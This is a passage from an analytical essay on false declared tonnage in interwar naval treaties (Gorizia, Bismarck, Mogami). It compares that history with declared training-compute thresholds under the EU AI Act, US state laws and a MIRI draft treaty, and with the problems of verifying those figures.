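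Britain made no formal complaint, and according to the blog the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the matter with Rome. It gives no reason, but several are possible. The Washington Treaty was due to expire in four months. Britain wanted Italy to join the new London treaty, which it did in 1938. The Spanish Civil War had begun in July, and Britain was trying to keep Italy out of it. A complaint would also have relied on an examination of a damaged ship that had come in for help. The treaty had no procedure for such a complaint, so if Italy had denied the charge, Britain could have done little except publish its figures or build heavier cruisers of its own.

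### The *Bismarck* calculation

With *Bismarck* the Admiralty had no dry dock, only the numbers Germany had sent. In July 1936, according to Weapons and Warfare, Germany reported a ship of 35,000 tons with a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26. The waterline length was 792 feet. A box with these dimensions would displace

792 × 118 × 26 ÷ 35 = 69,400 tons

The declared weight is 50.4 per cent of that, so the block coefficient comes out at 0.50.

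A coefficient of 0.50 is normal for a fast cruiser but low for a battleship, whose turrets and magazines need buoyancy towards the ends of the hull. The figures for other ships, which show how low it is, come from *German Navy*, a 1941 article by Francis McMurtrie, naval correspondent of the London *Daily Telegraph*. The last column gives the results of applying the displacement formula to them.

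| Ship | Length (ft) | Beam (ft) | Draught (ft) | Declared (tons) | Block coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Bismarck* | 792 | 118 | 26 | 35,000 | 0.50 |
| *Washington* | 750 | 108 | 28½ | 35,000 | 0.53 |
| *Littorio* | 762 | 106 | 28 | 35,000 | 0.54 |
| *Richelieu* (France) | 794 | 108½ | 26½ | 35,000 | 0.54 |
| *Lion* (Britain) | 781 | 105 | 30 | 40,000 | 0.57 |
| *King George V* | 740 | 103 | 27⅔ | 35,000 | 0.58 |

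The draughts may not all refer to the same load, and *Littorio*'s weight was also false. Even so, *Bismarck* has the widest hull in the table, the shallowest draught and the lowest coefficient. If its hull had been as full as the others, with a coefficient of 0.53 to 0.58, the same dimensions would have given between 37,000 and 40,000 tons. A suspicious constructor could have calculated this from the German figures alone, but not the true weight, because the draught was false too.

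How far Germany understated the *Bismarck*'s draught depends on the load assumed. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives a "standard draught" of 9.33 metres, while Germany reported 7.9 metres (25 feet 11 inches). It also gives the hull's area at the waterline as 5,740 square metres, so each metre of draught corresponds to about 5,900 tonnes. Understating the draught by 1.43 metres would therefore understate the ship's weight by about 8,400 tonnes, which is almost exactly the amount by which it exceeded its declared weight.

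The match is a coincidence, because the two draughts are for different loads. NavWeaps lists 8.70 metres for *Bismarck* at standard displacement and 9.30 metres at its design load, which included part of the fuel. The website's block coefficient calculation supports this, since it uses an underwater volume equal to about 46,000 tonnes of seawater, some 2,000 more than the standard displacement on the same page. The 9.33-metre draught is therefore for a ship carrying fuel.

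For the same load, the gap is 0.8 metres, or about 4,700 tonnes. At the website's heavier standard displacement of 43,978 tonnes, the ship would float at about 9.0 metres, making the gap 1.1 metres, or about 6,400 tonnes. On either basis, the gap in draught doesn't account for about 2,000 tonnes of the excess, which come from a fuller hull than the German figures implied. At a draught of 7.9 metres, the real ship would have weighed about 37,600 tonnes, or 37,000 tons.

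Germany could have made its figures fit the real hull by reporting a draught of about 7.55 metres. That would have given a more ordinary block coefficient of 0.53, but the draught would have looked even shallower. Because photographs would show the true length and beam, an understated weight had to imply either too fine a hull or too shallow a draught.

Observing the finished ship would not have shown whether its reported draught was accurate. Full tanks and other loads made *Bismarck* sit about 1.3 metres deeper than at standard displacement. A ship that matched the reported draught at standard displacement would have floated at about 9.2 metres fully loaded, half a metre deeper than the real *Bismarck* did with no fuel.

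### How the Admiralty read the figures

According to Weapons and Warfare, the Director of Naval Construction, the Admiralty's chief designer, judged from the ship's unusually broad and shallow hull that it was meant mainly for the Baltic, against the Soviet Union, and some senior officers agreed. The idea was reasonable, since Germany's own harbours lay in shallow river mouths, where Raeder later said the deeper ships had trouble.

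By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division thought the Germans were probably lying about the ship. They thought it was larger, sat deeper in the water and was more heavily armed than reported, which suggested that Germany meant it for raids in the open ocean. They were right about the weight and draught, but the guns were 15 inches, only slightly larger than the reported 14.8.

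Constructors could use the same figures to doubt or defend Germany's declared tonnage for *Bismarck*. The ship's length times its beam was 23 per cent greater than *King George V*'s. If the British hull weighed a third of 35,000 tons, one enlarged in proportion would weigh about 2,700 tons more, and Germany would have had to save that weight somewhere. But German yards were known for welding, which was credited with saving 15 per cent of *Deutschland*'s hull weight, and the same percentage would save about 2,100 tons on a hull as large as *Bismarck*'s. A constructor who wanted to believe the German figure could account for most of the difference in this way.

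In December 1936 Captain Troubridge, the British naval attaché in Berlin, wrote that the Anglo-German agreement had been a masterstroke of German policy. He expected Germany to abandon it, as it had its other agreements, but not yet. The Director of Naval Intelligence and the commander of the Home Fleet saw this prediction, but the Foreign Office did not, possibly because the ambassador, Sir Eric Phipps, wanted Troubridge to keep to naval matters. Troubridge said after the war that he had been wary but had hoped the Germans would keep to the limits.

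Weapons and Warfare blames the government, which did not want a quarrel with Germany and preferred to believe the declared figure. This is plausible, but the account cites no documents, and in it the navy's chief designer also explains away the suspicious dimensions. If he honestly believed the ship was meant for the Baltic, ministers did not need to suppress anything. Academic studies take both sides of the story seriously. Maiolo (1996), in *I Believe the Hun is Cheating*, studied the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939 and took his title from a quotation expressing the suspicion of German cheating. Wark (1983), in *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys*, counted the Baltic among the myths of British naval intelligence.

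The doubts grew when the yard launched *Bismarck* in February 1939. According to NavWeaps, both British and American constructors were then sceptical of its shallow draught and reported displacement. Troubridge recalled that a British diplomat in Hamburg thought the ship was "drawing a good deal more than she should". The ship did not yet have its turrets, so to compare its draught with the reported one, the diplomat would have needed to know how much weight the yard had still to add.

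### What foreigners believed about Japanese cruisers

When the other powers accepted Japan's declared cruiser weights at London in 1930, they had little to check them against, because Japan had not been required to report the *Myōkō* class.

Foreign constructors had the most reason to doubt the declared tonnage of the Japanese cruiser *Mogami*. It was 1,500 tons less than that of the similarly armed American *Brooklyn* class, though *Mogami* had much more powerful engines. At the weight per horsepower of Italy's *Trento*, the extra machinery would weigh about 800 tons. Adding that to the *Brooklyn*s' 10,000 tons gives 10,800, close to *Mogami*'s real weight.

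This calculation needs the horsepower, which Japan did not have to report. But the guns alone made 8,500 tons doubtful, unless Japan's designers were much better than America's or had left out most of the armour. American intelligence had a much higher estimate by October 1942.

### Estimates after the ships had fought

British ships sank *Bismarck* on 27 May 1941. Four days later the Daily Express (1941) reported that a British officer who had watched it sink thought it might have been "nearer 50,000 tons". He believed it was larger than *Hood*, which at 42,000 tons had been regarded as the world's largest warship. The newspaper pointed out that, if so, Germany had been deceiving Britain since 1937.

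The officer's guess was close to *Bismarck*'s full-load displacement, which NavWeaps puts at 49,136 tons, but the declared 35,000 tons excluded fuel. A ship that really displaced 35,000 tons without fuel would have weighed about 43,000 with the same fuel aboard, so only about half of the apparent 15,000-ton lie was real. *Hood* also weighed far more at sea than its treaty figure, and fully loaded it was only about 5 per cent lighter than *Bismarck*.

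McMurtrie rejected the figure of 50,000 tons because nobody could judge a ship's displacement exactly from its appearance at sea. From the dimensions in the table, he concluded that *Bismarck* might have been as much as 40,000 tons standard. He was using the false draught, which allows at most about 40,000 tons. Because the ship was about as fast as *Prince of Wales* and had guns like those of other new battleships, he thought the extra weight must have gone into armour and watertight compartments. The damage the ship withstood before it sank supported this view.

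Questioning prisoners did not help the Admiralty much with the tonnage. British ships had rescued 110 men, of whom interrogators selected 75. Most of those questioned insisted the figure was 35,000 tons, but according to the report, the Germans had purposely kept much information from the crew. One man who had spent a long time on board during construction said that the German authorities left out fuel, feedwater, domestic water and stores when calculating tonnage, and counted only half the ammunition.

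On this basis the Admiralty thought the loaded ship was probably not far short of 50,000 tons. That was correct, but the figures do not add up to it. Adding the estimated 8,500 tons of fuel to 35,000 gives 43,500, and half the ammunition, the water and the stores might add another 2,000. The 35,000 tons must therefore have been false, even allowing for all the omissions the prisoner described. The report also overstated the ship's draught, putting it at 11 metres or more when the ship left port. A hull of that shape would have weighed about 55,000 tons at that depth, and the ship's maximum draught was about 10.5 metres.

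American intelligence soon came closer. *Tirpitz*, a Division of Naval Intelligence data card from August 1942, lists *Bismarck*'s sister ship at 41,500 tons standard, with a maximum draught of 33 feet 9 inches. The card doesn't show how the Americans arrived at the weight, but its draught is nearly correct, so the formula gives almost the same figure from its dimensions. At a block coefficient of 0.55, the loaded hull comes to 49,600 tons, and subtracting 8,000 tons of fuel leaves 41,600.

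The Admiralty's report of August 1941 contradicts two claims in Weapons and Warfare: that until after the war people believed the German battleships were about the same size as the new British ones, and that the British did not know *Bismarck*'s loaded weight. But the new doubts about *Bismarck*'s size did not spread to other ships. The same report calls *Prinz Eugen* a 10,000-ton cruiser, though the ship weighed about 14,000 tons, and lists a German destroyer at its declared 1,625 tons.

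### Not seeing, not believing and not acting

Foreign navies missed most of the overweight cruisers because they could not tell excess weight from fuel by looking at a ship. The *Zara* class was 1,300 to 1,700 tons over the treaty limit, which made the ships sit 20 to 26 inches deeper, but a full load of oil made them sit about 35 inches deeper. With more suspicion or more attachés, foreign navies would have listed more doubtful ships, but without the owner's plans and fuel records they could not have established a weight that would stand up in a dispute.

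The Admiralty had enough evidence to doubt the declared displacement of *Bismarck* but chose not to. This was a failure of judgement rather than observation, though the evidence against the figure was weaker than it looks now. In 1937 intelligence officers could point to the ship's strange shape, but the constructors had an explanation for it. Neither group could calculate the actual displacement without the true draught, which only Germany knew.

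*Gorizia* is the only case where Britain had measured the ship, or could have, and still did nothing. The Admiralty could also have learned from it. *Gorizia* was in dock a month after Germany sent its figures for *Bismarck*, so by September 1936 the navy knew that another power had declared a false tonnage to stay within its legal limit. No account connects this discovery with the doubts that arose about *Bismarck* a few months later.

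The only firm response was the higher battleship ceiling of 1938, a response to Japan, which had sent no figures. Japan's refusal to answer gave the other powers a reason to act without proof. Germany had sent a complete set of dimensions, so to act on its breach, Britain would have had to call those figures false based on an estimate. The false report therefore protected Germany better than silence would have. When the constructors became sceptical in February 1939, the higher ceiling already covered *Bismarck*'s true weight, so Britain could have objected only to the false report and its effect on the 35 per cent ratio.

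An earlier challenge might not have changed the British ships either. Britain laid down the first two of the *King George V* class on 1 January 1937, before the intelligence officers had made their case, and larger guns would have required a new design. By August 1940, according to NavWeaps, the Royal Navy accepted that none of these ships could defeat *Bismarck* alone and planned to send its battleships against it in groups.

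## Declared training compute as a modern parallel

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence by training compute, a physical quantity that developers calculate and report, as navies did with tons. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The largest models have taken more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

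The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the European Union's AI Act, calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable measure for now. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily, even before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet.

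### Two ways to count

The guidelines accept any method that is accurate enough and describe two. The first works from the chips, as a dockyard works from a hull's dimensions:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach on average. It is the counterpart of the block coefficient, because an outsider may learn the other three terms but only the operator knows this one well. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of a language model reported 370,000 hours of use on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 per cent, which at a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35 per cent, the same hours would give 4.6 × 10^23.

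The second method works from the model, as designers add up the weights of a ship's parts. For many large language models,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, each roughly a word or part of a word. The 6 in the formula comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. By this formula, a model of 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one of 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model took more compute because it was trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

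### Triggers and caps

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, the Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after it decided that some of its reference models were unrepresentative because academic and non-profit groups had trained them for research.

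The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, report the compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated the figure. It may argue that the model is weaker than its compute implies, but must supply evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

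California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with revenue above 500 million dollars a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Like the European Act, both laws allow a developer to continue training past the threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that an AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction, and it wants a limit on AI development that nobody may exceed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead.

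| Rule or proposal | Line (FLOP) | Effect above the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with notification and safety duties |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Report and approval before training |
| MIRI draft | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | Prohibition |

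Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to hand over the training code and give access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. But the notes to the same article describe "reporting but not approval" in this range. Another version, *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI authors, treats 30 days without an answer as approval. The notes may be left over from a looser version of this kind.

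The naval treaties also had both kinds of line. The 35,000-ton limit was a cap, while the 600-ton line for small warships only decided whether a ship counted toward a total. A wrong figure has more serious consequences under a cap. The American navy was so wary of breaking one that *Pensacola* was completed 900 tons under it. A company that unexpectedly passes 10^25 only has to notify the Commission and take on more duties, so it has less reason to leave a margin and, if it is dishonest, less to gain from a false figure. Under the MIRI draft, a false figure could conceal a forbidden model.

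No treaty in force caps training compute. According to Axios, the United States announced two measures on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. They are a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, neither of which sets a limit, and the next exchange is due by November.

### What goes into the total

Most of the operations in these definitions are either training or the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has written. Pre-training is the main run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning does so by rewarding good answers. The table compares the European count for the 10^25 line with MIRI's definition of a training run.

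| Work | European Union | MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, with a separate cap |
| Making synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Apparently outside the definition |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Each one is a run of its own |
| Training a "parent" model that teaches this one | Left out | A run of its own |
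| Evaluations | Left out | Outside the definition |
| Use after release | Left out | Outside the definition |

California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments.

Declared training compute leaves out the compute used to run a model after release, as standard displacement left out fuel. Running a model doesn't change its parameters, and the compute this takes depends mostly on how many people use it. A rule that counted it would burden a popular model more than an unpopular one of equal ability, much as counting fuel would have burdened a navy that had to cross an ocean. But fuel gave a ship range and no extra armour, whereas a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, can solve harder problems if it has more compute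 while in use. The compute left out is therefore closer to fighting power than fuel was.

The European approach does not count failed experiments whose results the developer discards, because they help the model only through what the staff learned. Navies likewise did not add the weight of an experimental ship such as *Yūbari* to that of the next ship. The MIRI draft applies its cap to each run, so a failed run above 10^24 would still be a violation. But it sets no total for a country's runs below the cap, just as the Washington Treaty set no total for cruisers.

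Synthetic data caused the most obvious dispute. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, since the developer needed them all to find the ten. A submission in the German Bundestag lobby register asked for the removal of this item, arguing that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute for the part they use. The final guidelines kept the item but excluded public synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

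The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. For ordinary models it covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, while for the 10^25 threshold it is the cumulative total, including the operations used to generate synthetic data. The London treaty of 1930 similarly defined standard displacement one way for surface ships and another for submarines.

Even the unit of training compute varies. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Under the MIRI draft, the total is either the number of operations or the equivalent in operations on 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher. If the draft converts by the length of the numbers, as it does when rating chips, a run on 32-bit numbers would count double. By comparison, the long ton and the metric ton differed by only 1.6 per cent.

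The count can also grow after release, because the European Commission treats a provider's later development as part of the same model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The MIRI draft is stricter with existing models. It would not order anyone to destroy them, but it would cap further training on them at 10^23 FLOP. That is 3 per cent of the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, whereas the Washington Treaty let *Nagato* gain 3,000 tons, or 9 per cent.

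### The same project on either side of the line

Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. The developer also fine-tunes and tests the model, generates private synthetic data and keeps a tenth of it, and runs some experiments that fail. The figures for these other activities are invented, and all figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

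| Work | Parameter updates only | European cumulative count | All work before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Synthetic data that the developer kept | – | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Synthetic data that the developer discarded | – | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Evaluations | – | – | 0.3 |
| Failed experiments | – | – | 1.5 |
| Total | 8.1 | 10.5 | 12.3 |

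The European threshold is 10 in these units. The project is under it on the first count and over it on the other two. Without the discarded samples, the cumulative count would be 8.34, which is below the threshold. The project is far below the California law's threshold on any count, but its pre-training run alone is seven times the cap in the MIRI draft.

The totals differ by half, although the developer has hidden nothing. Honest disagreements over shells, crew weights and provisions could change a 10,000-ton cruiser's figure by only about 1.3 per cent. The Washington definition had gaps, but it covered a well-known list of items, and most of the weight was steel. The Commission thinks training methods change too quickly for a precise and exhaustive list of what to count to be feasible. Its general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities,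 and it supplements this rule with examples.

The Commission also accepts an error of 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A provider that honestly estimates 8.1 × 10^24 may have used up to 10.5 × 10^24, which is over the threshold. The two significant figures in the notification therefore imply more precision than the estimate has. On a 10,000-ton cruiser, the same margin would be 3,000 tons, far more than the excess of any *Zara*.

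The 30 per cent margin matters less than it would have in a naval treaty, because training compute grows so fast. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows 30 per cent in about two months.

### Capability per FLOP

From *Nelson* to *North Carolina*, horsepower per ton grew about 2.4 times in fourteen years, or 6.6 per cent a year. Some of that growth came from the newer ship's thinner armour belt.

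AI developers improve much faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That interval corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Scher and colleagues use a round figure of three times a year. At the naval rate, a threefold gain would have taken 17 years.

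Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question how general this gain is. The earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations in small experiments and, with others from the literature, could account for less than a 100-fold gain. When they also measured how methods behave at different scales, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Most of this came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Over eleven years, a 100-fold gain averages 1.5 times a year and a 6,930-fold gain averages 2.2 times.

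The choice of estimate matters a great deal for a fixed cap. The table shows how much 2025 compute it would take to match a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP if researchers kept improving their methods.

| Yearly gain | After two years | After four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2.2 times | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^26 |

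At the lowest rate, the cap would hold reasonably well for some years. At the higher rates, a legal model would soon match models that had needed many times the limit. Averages also hide jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. The naval treaties did not ban design work, so Japan could plan *Yamato* while they were still in force.

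Ranking models by training compute can place a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI (2025) concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. The company had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. OpenAI published neither compute figure, so the comparison is only probable. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again.

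Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the experts who favoured a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

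The European threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, so it has to rise as they use more training compute. MIRI's cap would have to fall as each operation achieves more, because it is meant to keep models below a dangerous level of ability. In an emergency, the head of the technical body under MIRI's proposed treaty could change the cap immediately, for up to thirty days, without waiting for the member states. In 1938 the naval powers needed three months to raise the battleship limit after the United States invoked the escalator clause.

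### Who can check the figure

The main evidence of training compute is the developer's own records. Wouter Seinen, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, objected that it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit the computation. The guidelines answer only part of this objection. They require providers to record their method, assumptions and uncertainty, which is more than the naval treaties required.

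The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office first used this power on 29 August 2026. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The article mentions no request about compute. Still, a regulator with legal power over a company is in a much stronger position than Britain, which could only accept Germany's figure or start a quarrel.

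Outsiders can estimate training compute from published details such as the number of chips, the length of the run or the size of the model. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their possible error. It expects the true value to lie, nine times out of ten, within a factor of about 3 for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and about 30 for "speculative" ones. A confident estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. An outsider could use it to detect a report that was wrong by a factor of ten, but not to tell whether a model near the threshold had crossed it. By contrast, a constructor using Germany's false dimensions for *Bismarck* could calculate a displacement of up to 40,000 tons, within 8 per cent of the true weight.

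Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Suppose an observer finds one that draws 100 megawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, it could hold some 71,000 chips. Running for 90 days at half their peak speed, they would perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 27 times the European threshold. But the operator may also use the chips to serve customers and run experiments. If 5 per cent of the work went into one model, that model took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and if half did, it took ten times as much. Similarly, a British officer in a boat beside *Gorizia* could have estimated the ship's total weight from how deep it sat in the water, but not how much of that weight was oil, which standard displacement excludes.

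MIRI's draft would address this by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site open to inspectors. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The limit is 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week for 10^22 FLOP, and so would need about two years for 10^24. A register of chips gives an upper limit on what a country could train, but to learn what it did train, inspectors would also have to see how it used them.

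### What writers on AI take from arms control

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty twice, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have and for requiring them to declare what they own. Both points are correct, since the powers scrapped many battleships and exchanged lists of the rest. Scher and colleagues don't mention the false tonnages in either passage. But their draft treats declarations as only a starting point and adds inspections, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers, none of which the Washington Treaty had.

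*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that the American think tank R Street Institute published before a meeting between Trump and Xi, draws the opposite lesson. It recommends talks but no binding limits, arguing that a party that honours limits loses to one that doesn't. It cites the Washington Treaty to show that a state can leave openly and then build as it likes, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, to show that a state can stay in and cheat. Japan did both, cheating with *Mogami* before its obligations ended and building *Yamato* as it liked afterwards.

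R Street also claims that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", because a model's parameter count does not track its capability. But tonnage was also a poor guide to fighting power, and outsiders could not verify it. Compute has the same two weaknesses, so it is a closer equivalent than R Street allows, though this hardly makes a treaty easier to enforce. R Street's stronger argument is that other countries may not notice a violation in time. They did not notice most of Japan's and Italy's violations, but in 1938 they raised their own battleship limit in response to what they suspected.

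Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject limits altogether. They expect China to cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, and they blame the failure of Versailles on a lack of political will to enforce it. The British silence over *Gorizia* supports this last point. They also argue that the hours of chip use behind AI are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", though they note that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this claim.

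Their alternative is to deny China advanced chips, tools and access to cloud computing. This is hard to reconcile with their argument against inspection, because a government that can track chips well enough to keep them from a rival could also count them. They admit that the present controls leak, and point to criminal charges in Singapore and to Chinese buyers of cloud services. Counting chips is still easier than finding out what their owner did with them, so the argument against inspection is stronger for hours of use than for the number of chips.

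Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), published in War on the Rocks, a journal on military affairs, bases its argument on nuclear arms control. In 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year for a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

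Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. He warns that each improvement in monitoring could make agreement harder. Inspectors who check a data centre also learn about its owner's commercial and military work, so the owner restricts access. This leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. Better analysis makes the problem worse because the other side can draw more secrets from the same data. Daley wants joint tests of what monitoring would reveal before governments commit. He calls it "conjecture" that monitors could separate proof of compliance from a rival's secrets.

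The naval powers avoided this problem by leaving inspection out of their treaties. This made the treaties easier to agree, but governments that filed false figures faced few consequences. Daley considers it defensible to monitor training compute for now, because a large run needs so many chips and so much power, but does not consider compute a permanent measure of capability.

### A finished run leaves no hull

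*Gorizia* had been in service for more than four years when the British dockyard had the chance to measure it. Anyone who can get a ship into a dock can find its weight, even years after its owner declared a false one. Training compute cannot be measured this way after the run ends, because the chips go on to other work and the model contains no record of how many operations produced it.

An inspector with a copy of the model could count its parameters, one of the two quantities in the second formula, but could not find the number of training tokens in the file. In the example of a model with 100 billion parameters, each token takes about 6 × 10^11 operations, so the model passes 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. To check the token count, the inspector would need logs from the time of training or the word of people who were there. Records do survive, but the Allies got the German navy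 memorandum that gave them the true weights of its battleships only after defeating Germany.

A violation of a compute limit also leaves less time to respond. Italy took more than five years to build *Littorio*, so a rival that discovered the excess early could have begun a ship of its own, whereas a large training run takes months. A navy could also scrap an illegal cruiser, but a developer can copy a finished model in minutes, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Daley therefore argues that finding a forbidden run only after training provides "information, not a warning", and that monitoring must happen during the run.

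Regulators can test a model directly once they have access to it, whereas foreign navies learned how much damage *Bismarck* could take only by fighting it. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation. But a test measures what the model can do, which depends on methods and data as well as compute, so it cannot show whether the declared number of operations was correct.
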